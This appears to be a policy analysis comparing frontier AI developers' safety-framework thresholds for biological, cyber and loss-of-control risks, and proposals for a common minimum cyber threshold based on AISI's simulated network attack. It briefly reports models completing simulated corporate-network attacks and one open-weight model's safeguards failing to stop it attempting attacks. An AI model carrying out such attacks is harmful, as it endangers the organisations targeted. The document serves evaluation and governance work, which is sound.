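This gives OpenAI two partly different sets of thresholds, one voluntary and one legal. For biology, both documents describe a dangerous model in the same words, so a model that reaches the voluntary High level should also reach the second legal tier. For cyberattack, the second legal tier adds a condition about helping small organizations, so a model could reach High without reaching that tier. For loss of control, only the legal document has tiers. At Anthropic, the difference is clearest in cyber, where the compliance framework has tiers and the voluntary policy has no threshold.

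A company can reasonably have two documents if the voluntary one is stricter, because it then promises more than the law requires. But the legal document sometimes covers a danger that the voluntary one leaves out. Someone who read only the voluntary frameworks would therefore miss some thresholds, while someone who read only the legal ones might miss a voluntary promise that no state can enforce. Two companies' thresholds could also become more alike in their legal documents and less alike in their voluntary ones.

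### Who signed, and who checks

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Meta must still obey the AI Act, but it can show compliance in other ways, so the Code's rules about tiers don't bind it directly. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list either.

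The EU gained enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, 3% would be $300 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

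The Commission has begun to use its powers. Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents: how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In early December it was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

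These questions start from incidents, not from whether one company's tiers are higher than another's. But questions about risk assessment could lead the AI Office to compare tiers, and it is better placed to do so than any outsider because signatories must send it their unredacted frameworks. Staffing may be the main obstacle. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter had called for 100 in the Commission's AI safety unit. An open letter described by Uuk says that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and urges the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims.

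California relies on companies even more openly. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from November, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. On this view, companies' thresholds can differ at first, because the differences give regulators something to compare. But the comparison requires detail, and a year after the law passed, the report still treats how detailed frameworks should be as one of California's early choices. It also calls for stronger evaluation of models and a response to fully automated AI research, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention. One author now works at Anthropic and another at the state agency that receives incident reports, so the report is well informed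 but not entirely an outside assessment.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the threshold definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. It doesn't require the department to recommend common capability levels.

A federal regulator could do more to make thresholds alike. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer, describes three major proposals in Congress as of early December, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, so one regulator would have to decide how much danger is acceptable for all companies' models. A draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators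 inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act includes no binding federal safety standards, so it would probably do less to make thresholds alike. Repeated decisions to block or allow models could still establish a common threshold over time.

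## Do thresholds converge because of shared evidence, coordination or imitation?

Shared evidence, coordination and imitation have all played a role, but in different parts of the frameworks. Developers probably chose similar dangers because they drew on the same small community of experts. Some of the labels and wording look copied. Joint work has mostly described existing agreement, without settling how capable a model must be to cross a threshold. New evidence may have changed some thresholds, but usually at one company at a time and not always in the same direction.

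### What each explanation predicts

*The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), by Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, gives the best-known sociological explanation of why organizations in the same field grow alike. It describes three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from bodies that an organization depends on, such as governments. Mimetic pressure leads organizations to copy one another, especially when they are unsure what to do. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members share training and ideas and move between employers.

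A single organization can face all three. *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) retells one of the pair's examples, the New York public television station WNET. After budget cuts, the station had to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. It also hired consultants, who were recommending the same few structures to organizations across the country. The station ended up looking like any other broadcaster.

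Imitation is also called mimetic pressure. Coordination through an industry body is closest to normative pressure. The new AI laws exert coercive pressure, though they have done more to align which dangers companies list than where they set their thresholds. Shared evidence could explain convergence without any of these pressures, because companies may agree simply after learning the same facts.

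| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | Thresholds change soon after a finding, and developers cite it | Developers respond to the same finding in opposite ways |
| Coordination | Several developers' thresholds move closer after joint work | Thresholds stay apart or drift further apart after joint work |
| Imitation | Later texts repeat the form and wording of earlier ones without new reasons | Later texts give their own grounds, or both texts borrow from an older source |

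### The choice of dangers

The Frontier Model Forum is the main place where developers work together on thresholds. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the forum's list of *Publications*, its first paper on safety frameworks appeared in November 2024. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks by then, so the forum's papers can't explain why those companies chose similar dangers to cover, though private conversations between its founders might.

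The companies also had a common source outside the industry. The forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) cites similar discussions elsewhere, including a paper by the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink from June 2023, three months before Anthropic published the first framework. A company could therefore have picked biology without looking at its rivals.

Developers' agreement on including biology reflects shared judgment more than shared evidence. The early trials by RAND and OpenAI found no statistically significant benefit from language models in planning a biological attack. Developers still included biology because experts thought later models might be dangerous and an attack could be catastrophic.

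By June 2025, the forum saw a consensus on three dangers: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that behave autonomously in dangerous ways. Every member's framework covered at least two of them. In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the forum says these frameworks suit risks that are credible, severe, greater than those of existing tools, and either very fast or irreversible.

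That list closely matches four of the five tests that OpenAI had published two months earlier. It omits the fifth, whether a risk is measurable, which is the test that loss of control is most likely to fail. OpenAI's thinking may have shaped the forum's text, or both may have come from the same earlier discussions.

Coordination probably did more to get companies to publish frameworks than to align their thresholds. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all released frameworks in February 2025, nine months after signing the Seoul commitments and three months after the forum's paper on what a framework should contain. But they structured their thresholds differently. Meta defined threat scenarios, Microsoft graded abilities on four levels, and Amazon set a single level for each danger.

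### Two levels and their labels

Several developers set a lower weapons threshold for help to novices and a higher one for help to experts. Two companies could have arrived at this distinction separately, because a model that can explain a known weapon to an amateur poses a different problem from one that can help a specialist invent a new one.

The record is mixed. OpenAI's beta framework of December 2023 already distinguished between novices and experts. Anthropic added its higher weapons threshold in March 2025, but it gave its own reason and was concerned with a different actor, a state programme. Google DeepMind still has no higher weapons threshold, although it belongs to the same forum and has access to much of the same research. That would be surprising if the evidence clearly supported having two levels.

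Imitation is easier to see in the labels. Microsoft grades models as low, medium, high or critical, as OpenAI's beta did, but both companies may have borrowed the scale from software security specialists, who have graded flaws this way for years.

Developers' frameworks agree more on labels than on the capability levels those labels describe. In its detailed levels for CBRN weapons, Microsoft rates a model critical if it "significantly lowers the barriers" for a low-skilled actor to develop and deliver a known weapon. Under OpenAI's current framework, that ability alone would make a model only High.

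### The wording

Some phrases are too specific for coincidence to be a comfortable explanation.

| Shared wording | Earlier text | Later text | Another possible source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Highly dangerous novel threat" | OpenAI, December 2023 | Microsoft, February 2025 | None obvious |
| "Critical Capability" Levels or Thresholds | Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Amazon, February 2025 | None obvious |
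| Low, medium, high, critical | OpenAI, December 2023 | Microsoft, February 2025 | Severity ratings in software security |
| "Significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift | Several developers | Several developers | Ordinary English |

Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so it may have had closer contact with OpenAI's staff than other companies did. The first two rows are still the best evidence of copying, because the companies could have expressed the same ideas in many other ways.

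Anthropic hoped that its policy would inspire other companies, and it calls good risk governance "proportional, iterative, and exportable". The policy's structure seems to have spread more widely than its terminology. Other developers adopted the rule that dangerous abilities trigger stronger safeguards, but neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind adopted AI Safety Levels.

In spring 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also had similar clauses about rivals with weaker safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, both clauses allowed the company to reconsider its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without comparable protection, but required it to remain more protective than the rival. The two companies seem unlikely to have devised such similar terms independently, though they faced the same commercial problem. Anthropic has since replaced its clause.

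Research on other industries suggests why companies might copy form more than substance. *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* examines how the buyers in 539 corporate acquisitions from 1988 to 1993 chose their investment bankers. Companies copied common choices, the choices of certain kinds of company, and choices that seemed to have worked. Uncertainty made them copy common choices more, but not successful ones, which they copied only when the results were very visible.

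Nobody has seen a threshold prevent a biological attack, so AI developers cannot choose which threshold to copy by its track record. They can only copy what is common or what a leading company does.

### METR's template

Companies can copy more directly from METR's example safety framework, which is in the public domain and comes as an editable document with sections for the company to fill in. The framework, last updated in August 2025, draws on the EU Code of Practice and METR's own survey of existing policies, so a company that uses it borrows indirectly from other developers.

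The template's tier for chemical and biological weapons explicitly borrows from them. It covers models that significantly improve a non-expert's chances of making or using a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. METR presumes that a model has reached this tier if it performs about as well on biological benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. According to METR, the developers of those models had decided as a precaution that the models may have reached a similar threshold.

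A company that adopted this tier would base its own standard on other companies' doubts, with no new evidence about the danger. METR allows evidence, such as a laboratory trial, to change the answer. Hong and colleagues published a trial six months later that was too small to overturn METR's presumption, but a company that had copied the tier would still need to weigh the result for itself.

Developers have also influenced METR. METR's template requires that thousands of hours of testing fail to find a universal jailbreak, and cites Anthropic's research on Constitutional Classifiers. Its tiers for cyberattack and AI research use tasks that take an expert eight hours, while Anthropic's original policy used tasks of two to eight hours to test autonomy. But METR introduced the idea of such policies, so it is hard to say who influenced whom.

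The largest developers don't appear to have adopted the template's levels. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't use its eight-hour standard in their current thresholds. The closest parallel is in how METR and Anthropic divide their categories. METR separated sabotage from AI research because the two may require different abilities, and Anthropic made a similar separation in February 2026. Two months later, Google DeepMind instead merged misalignment and AI research into one category.

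### Has joint work brought thresholds closer?

The forum's Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream aims to create standardized protocols and metrics for assessing capabilities, but the forum's papers on thresholds are mostly surveys of what members already do.

In May 2025, the forum described its six members' biological thresholds as "slight variations" on one idea: a model that, compared with other available resources, significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. If this joint statement had made the thresholds converge, later versions should be closer to it.

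Some developers' thresholds later diverged from the others. Google DeepMind's earlier threshold concerned a "low-resourced actor" and a mass casualty event. By April 2026, it also covered actors with medium resources and depended on expected harm. It moved closer to the others in one respect, by adopting a baseline without generative AI. Anthropic's earlier threshold had a 2023 baseline, but its current threshold for non-novel weapons has none, although the Frontier Model Forum called a baseline necessary for measuring marginal risk. OpenAI didn't change its wording.

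The same questions have also stayed open. In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum suggested that its members should agree on what counts as "significant" uplift, and its cyber report repeated that suggestion word for word nine months later. The report also described an emerging consensus on cyber operations, but Anthropic removed cyber operations from its policy 11 days later.

Coordination does not explain the wording of current thresholds well, but it may have had more effect in private. Frontier Model Forum members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, and *FMF Information Sharing* lists dangerous biological, cyber and autonomous capabilities among the subjects it covers. Companies that exchange findings on these subjects could reach similar judgments even if their published thresholds still differ.

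### The planned standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a more ambitious body, modeled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organization that oversees US brokers. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that the three were working on the idea, which came from Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

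Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tentatively call their proposed safety group the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They had first wanted federal oversight, but *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. In late September, the authority was still a plan, and the companies had not announced a chief executive or any enforcement powers.

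Li Jia (李佳) gives the fullest account of the authority's proposed work in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors, and specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises. It would also set standards and benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation. These could give its members a common threshold for testing, though not necessarily for safeguards.

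The proposed standards body may have limited effect because Meta and many open-weight developers were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations. Some people in the industry also worried that it could shut competitors out. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

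The authority is very unlikely to explain any similarity between current thresholds, because the most recent of them dates from July 2026. Li reports that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. If they do, they will be coordinating partly in response to government pressure.

### The role of new evidence

The case for shared evidence is strongest for developers' judgments about whether a model has reached a threshold. Between May and August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both concluded that they could no longer rule out dangerous biological abilities in their leading models. Each ran many of its own tests, and their models were improving at about the same time. Imitation may also have played a part, since Anthropic acted first and OpenAI would have looked careless if it had ignored similar results.

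Outside testers give companies more evidence in common. OpenAI and Anthropic both use SecureBio's virology questions, and AISI runs the same simulated cyberattacks on several companies' models. Shared tests make it easier for companies to agree about what a model can do, but companies still have to decide how much ability is too much.

Evidence may also have led companies to revise their thresholds, though most of it was about how well their own rules worked. In April 2026, Anthropic conceded in the Claude Opus 4.7 system card that many models met its threshold for novel weapons if the threshold was read literally. It reworded the threshold the next month, though it didn't give this as its reason. Earlier, in October 2024, it changed its policy to note that it couldn't confidently predict from its tests how a model's abilities would grow as the model was scaled up.

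The revisions of spring 2026 went in different directions. Google DeepMind added lower thresholds in April to catch risks earlier, while Anthropic made its threshold for novel weapons harder to reach in May. Both companies knew that models were becoming more capable, and they may still have been responding to the same evidence, since it can reveal a gap in one framework and an overly broad rule in another. But shared evidence can't be making thresholds alike if it leads to opposite revisions.

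### Why the explanations are hard to separate

The same few people and organizations appear in all three explanations. METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks, surveys them, publishes a template for them, has tested OpenAI's models, and reviews Anthropic's risk reports. If OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted a suggestion from METR, it could count as shared evidence if METR had given them a test result, coordination if METR had brought them together, or imitation if METR had shown one company's text to the other.

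The planned authority could add to this overlap. Its list of possible science advisers included METR's chief executive Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the US government's centre for AI standards, though some people on the list had not yet been approached. Staff also carry ideas between companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example.

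Companies seldom publish the reasons that would show why their thresholds converge. On its policy page, Anthropic uses the same short phrase to explain its May 2026 change to the novel weapons threshold and its July change to the AI research threshold. It gave fuller reasons only for the July change, so outsiders can't tell whether the new wording in May came from a test result, an adviser or a discussion with another company.

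A dated record of what prompted each revision would help separate these explanations. Without one, readers can tell from a shared phrase that two texts are related, but not whether the company that published later checked that the phrase was right.

### Is agreement a sign that the thresholds are right?

Agreement is good evidence only if the companies could have disagreed. Suppose a proposed threshold is as likely to be well placed as badly placed, and each of three companies judges it correctly 70% of the time. If they judge independently and all three approve, the chance that it is well placed is:

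0.7³ ÷ (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 93%

If two of them copy the first, the chance that they are right stays at 70%. Suppose instead there is an 80% chance that all three follow one adviser, who is also right 70% of the time, and a 20% chance that they judge independently. Their agreement raises the chance that they are right to only about 72%.

Real companies fall somewhere between copying thresholds and setting them independently. A company that borrows a threshold and has its own biologists check it adds some information, even if it doesn't change the wording. But companies that use the same tests can make the same mistakes. If high scores on virology questions are weak evidence of success in a laboratory, both OpenAI and Anthropic will overestimate the danger, and their agreement won't reveal the error.

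Eleven of the twelve policies in METR's survey address biological or chemical weapons, but they don't come from eleven separate investigations, so the agreement on which dangers to cover is weaker evidence than the count suggests. The case for including biology depends on arguments about how an attack could happen and how many people it could kill, and it would be just as strong if only one company had accepted them.

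The companies also share a commercial interest in thresholds that let them keep releasing models. Even if they never read each other's frameworks, they could all set their thresholds too high for this reason. Evidence from people who don't sell models is therefore a better test of a threshold than its adoption by another developer, provided those people didn't also advise the developers.

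## Can a common minimum threshold be derived from the existing ones?

Researchers have proposed common minimums for cyberattack and AI research, but they do not yet have the evidence to set one for biological weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, from July 2026, is the most detailed attempt. Its cyber minimum is simple enough for outsiders to check, but it comes from test results rather than the companies' own thresholds. By early December, no developer or regulator had announced that it would adopt any of these minimums.

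### A floor and a shared test

The researchers call their minimum a "floor", a level of danger at which every company would have to strengthen its safeguards, though a company could act sooner. Everyone would measure models the same way, so outsiders could check whether a model had reached the floor.

A common minimum that every company has already accepted must be set at the least cautious company's threshold. Suppose three companies strengthen their safeguards when a model scores 20, 40 and 60 respectively on some scale of danger. All three agree that a model at 60 needs stronger safeguards, so the common minimum is 60. It would stop a fourth company from waiting until 80, but the first three wouldn't have to change anything.

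The researchers apply this logic to AI research and set the floor at progress five times the usual rate for at least three months. That is close to OpenAI's threshold and harder to reach than Anthropic's. This logic doesn't work for cyberattacks, because Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyber threshold and the three companies therefore have no common minimum. The researchers had to find that floor another way.

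### Adding up expected harm

For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the researchers want to express every threshold as expected harm. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from each success. They add up the results, subtract the same total for a world without AI, and multiply the difference by a factor for how widely the company releases the model.

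Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Kind of attack | Without AI | With AI | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam emails | 1,000 × 10% × $10,000 = $1 million | 1,500 × 12% × $10,000 = $1.8 million | $0.8 million |
| Network break-ins | 10 × 20% × $1 million = $2 million | 12 × 50% × $1 million = $6 million | $4 million |

The model adds $4.8 million of harm a year if anyone can use it through a public service, which has a release factor of 1. The figure rises to $9.6 million if open weights have a factor of 2, and falls to $240,000 if access for vetted customers has a factor of 0.05. A regulator that accepts at most $1 million of added harm a year could therefore allow only the release to vetted customers.

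### The proposed cyber floor

The minimum cyber threshold uses The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. A model reaches the threshold if it completes the whole attack within 100 million tokens. Testers must decide in advance how many attempts to make and which software the model will use to act.

The researchers considered requiring a particular success rate, such as 5%, but thought companies would dispute any specific figure. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack, so they saw the first completion as a clear change in ability. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have reached the floor in spring 2026, although OpenAI had a cyber threshold and Anthropic did not.

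The researchers added a statistical condition to prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, but it adds nothing, and one lucky run is still enough. The condition requires the lower end of a confidence interval, the range of true success rates that fits the results reasonably well, to be above zero. Two successes in ten attempts pass, with an interval of roughly 3% to 56%, but so does one success in ten, with an interval of about 0.3% to 45%. The lower end is always above zero after a single success, because a model that has succeeded once can't have a success rate of zero.

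The number of attempts matters a great deal. This table gives the chance that a model reaches the floor.

| True success rate | 10 attempts | 20 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | Over 99% |

A model that succeeds 5% of the time would probably stay below the floor in a test of ten attempts but reach it in a test of fifty. Even ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of up to 31%. The researchers want testers to set the number of attempts beforehand, but they don't propose a number.

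A stricter rule could require the lower end of the interval to exceed 5%, which would take three successes in ten attempts. But the verdict on GPT-5.5 would then depend on the source, because AISI reported three successes while the researchers use a count of two from OpenAI's system card. Under the researchers' own rule, both counts give the same verdict.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, would also reach the floor. It succeeded in one of ten attempts when AISI tested it with CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, while the most capable US models got to step 28.5. If its true success rate is 10%, there is a 35% chance that it would fail all ten attempts in a repeat of the test, which would put it below the floor.

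A minimum threshold that triggers easily makes sense for an open-weight model like Kimi K3. A false alarm would only delay its release, whereas nobody can recall the weights after a missed warning. The model's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests.

The token limit creates another problem, because tokens cost much less with some models than others. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could give DeepSeek's model about 70 times as many tokens. In earlier tests, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved models' results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that always fails at 100 million tokens might therefore succeed with a budget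 an attacker could easily afford.

The best models can now do much more than this test requires. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two Astra models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12.

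The Last Ones can still serve as a minimum threshold, since a minimum only has to identify models when they first become dangerous. The researchers also want two higher minimums, one for models that discover flaws by themselves and another for models that break into well-defended targets. Zero Energy could be a starting point for the highest minimum.

### What the dollar figures can support

The researchers also estimated the harm that a model like Mythos Preview could do. They divided an estimated $500 billion in annual cybercrime losses among ten kinds of attack, then assumed how much AI would add to each. They concluded that an unfiltered public release would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. They compared this with $1 billion, a figure taken from SB 53, although the law applies it to a single incident, not a year's total.

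These figures illustrate the method, but they don't show where the floor should be. The researchers chose most of the inputs themselves. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing and other common crimes, which don't require the ability the test measures. On the same assumptions, a model that failed every attempt at the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion a year. Anyone who treated $1 billion as a real limit would have to restrict models far weaker than those the floor covers.

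For serious attacks on large companies, the calculation uses Mythos Preview's 60% success rate on AISI's undefended network as its real-world chance of success. The researchers' other estimate, which multiplies the chances of success at each stage of an attack, is 8.4%. With that figure, these attacks would add about $2.5 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The researchers note this conflict but don't resolve it.

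They also set the benefit to defenders at zero, which biases the total upward. Counting only the extra attacks that AI makes possible biases it downward, because this leaves out any help to criminals who would have attacked anyway.

The researchers accept that the dollar figures are uncertain, but argue that the floor would hold without them because it is based on the change from no completions to some. That defence is fair, but it means expected harm plays almost no part in setting the floor.

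### Why biology has no floor yet

For biology, the researchers found no test that still leaves models room to improve, is accepted by the wider field, and covers the whole process of an attack.

| Test | Room to improve | Main users | Covers the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's virology questions | Yes | OpenAI and Anthropic | No |
| Long written questions about biological threats | No | OpenAI | No |
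| Questions about laboratory protocols | Little | OpenAI | No |
| Uplift trials with people | Does not apply | Anthropic | Nearly |

Uplift trials come closest to providing a common minimum threshold, but outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's. In one series, the uplift ratio rose from 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 to 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just short of a cut-off of 2. The trials were small and the ratios had no confidence intervals, so either model could easily have scored above the cut-off by chance.

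Biology also lacks a useful historical record. Researchers can check estimates of cyber risk against thousands of real attacks, but sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for them to check estimates of biological risk in the same way.

The cyber test doesn't fully meet the three conditions either. The best models now complete almost 90% of its steps, the researchers were still waiting for independent replication, and the simulation starts after the attacker has entered the network. It is still much better than any biological test, because it measures the rest of a long attack and AISI has run it on several companies' models.

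The researchers describe what a minimum biological threshold might look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, and a computer would combine their estimates many times to allow for uncertainty. A model would reach the threshold if the uplift ratio at the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a preset figure, such as 2, and the gains came at the stages that now hold attackers back. Read literally, this is a precautionary standard, because a 10% chance of a doubling would be enough.

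The expert estimates for this don't exist yet. A consortium led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, is working on the problem for the EU, and SaferAI is responsible for the consortium's risk modelling.

### Replacing assumptions with estimates

These calculations take their structure from SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which divides the work into six steps. Modellers choose attack scenarios, break each into measurable parts, estimate the risk without AI, select suitable tests, ask experts how test results would change each part, and combine the answers.

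The experts estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if a particular task were the hardest its model could do. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, giving a best guess and a plausible range each time, then discuss their answers and revise them. A computer then draws repeatedly from the ranges to produce a spread of possible harm. Modellers could then say, for example, that they are 90% confident that a model scoring above a certain level will add more than $1 billion in expected annual damage.

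*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* follows the same steps but, for now, uses its own assumptions instead of a new expert panel and gives single figures rather than a range. Its cyber floor requires only one success, whereas Murray and colleagues count a model as able to do a task only if it succeeds more than nine times in ten. A single success is a better warning sign because attackers can try again, but reliable success is a better guide to how much harm will follow.

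Expert estimates can be wrong too. To test their review process, Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one expert, and spotting a false figure about existing attacks is easier than predicting the effect of a future model.

Experts' time is also scarce. For the companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a panel of human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of nine scenarios. The researchers tried using language models as estimators to cover more scenarios.

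### From a limit on risk to a test

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest how such estimates should affect decisions. They think developers should decide how much risk is too much, use that risk threshold to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those. A risk threshold might be the largest acceptable increase in the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Koessler and her co-authors consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably.

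Their approach would give the cyber floor a firmer basis. A regulator could set a limit on added harm, experts could estimate which test result corresponds to it, and companies would only have to run the test. The floor currently has a test, but no reliable way to link its results to a limit on harm. If a company asked why it should act at the first completion rather than the fifth, the best available answer would be that the first was a visible change.

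### Would anyone adopt it?

No regulator enforces a common floor. SB 53 penalizes a developer only for breaking its own framework. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Office has little power over the definitions it must enforce and can't easily compare them. The paper proposes publicly classifying companies' choices, such as when they stop testing, while leaving those choices to the companies. Companies would probably accept this more readily than a floor, but a company with weak standards could comply just by disclosing them.

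Developers have made more progress towards shared testing than towards agreeing on what level of danger should count as a threshold. In July 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role. In October, the White House and several leading companies released a voluntary statement of responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) presents it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation.

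OpenAI's November proposal for shared limits comes closer to a common minimum threshold. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, OpenAI suggests judging models partly by perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, but leaves the exact threshold open. Perplexity reflects general ability, so a limit based on it alone couldn't distinguish a model with dangerous biological capabilities from one with dangerous cyber capabilities.

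Experts don't agree on a method either. Participants in Oxford's *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* generally wanted several parties to set thresholds together, but they were divided over how to set them and how many thresholds there should be.

A model that reaches the cyber floor needs "enhanced safeguards", but the researchers don't specify a common set, so anyone who adopted the floor would have to decide which safeguards to require. Two companies could accept the same floor, get the same test result and still protect their models very differently.
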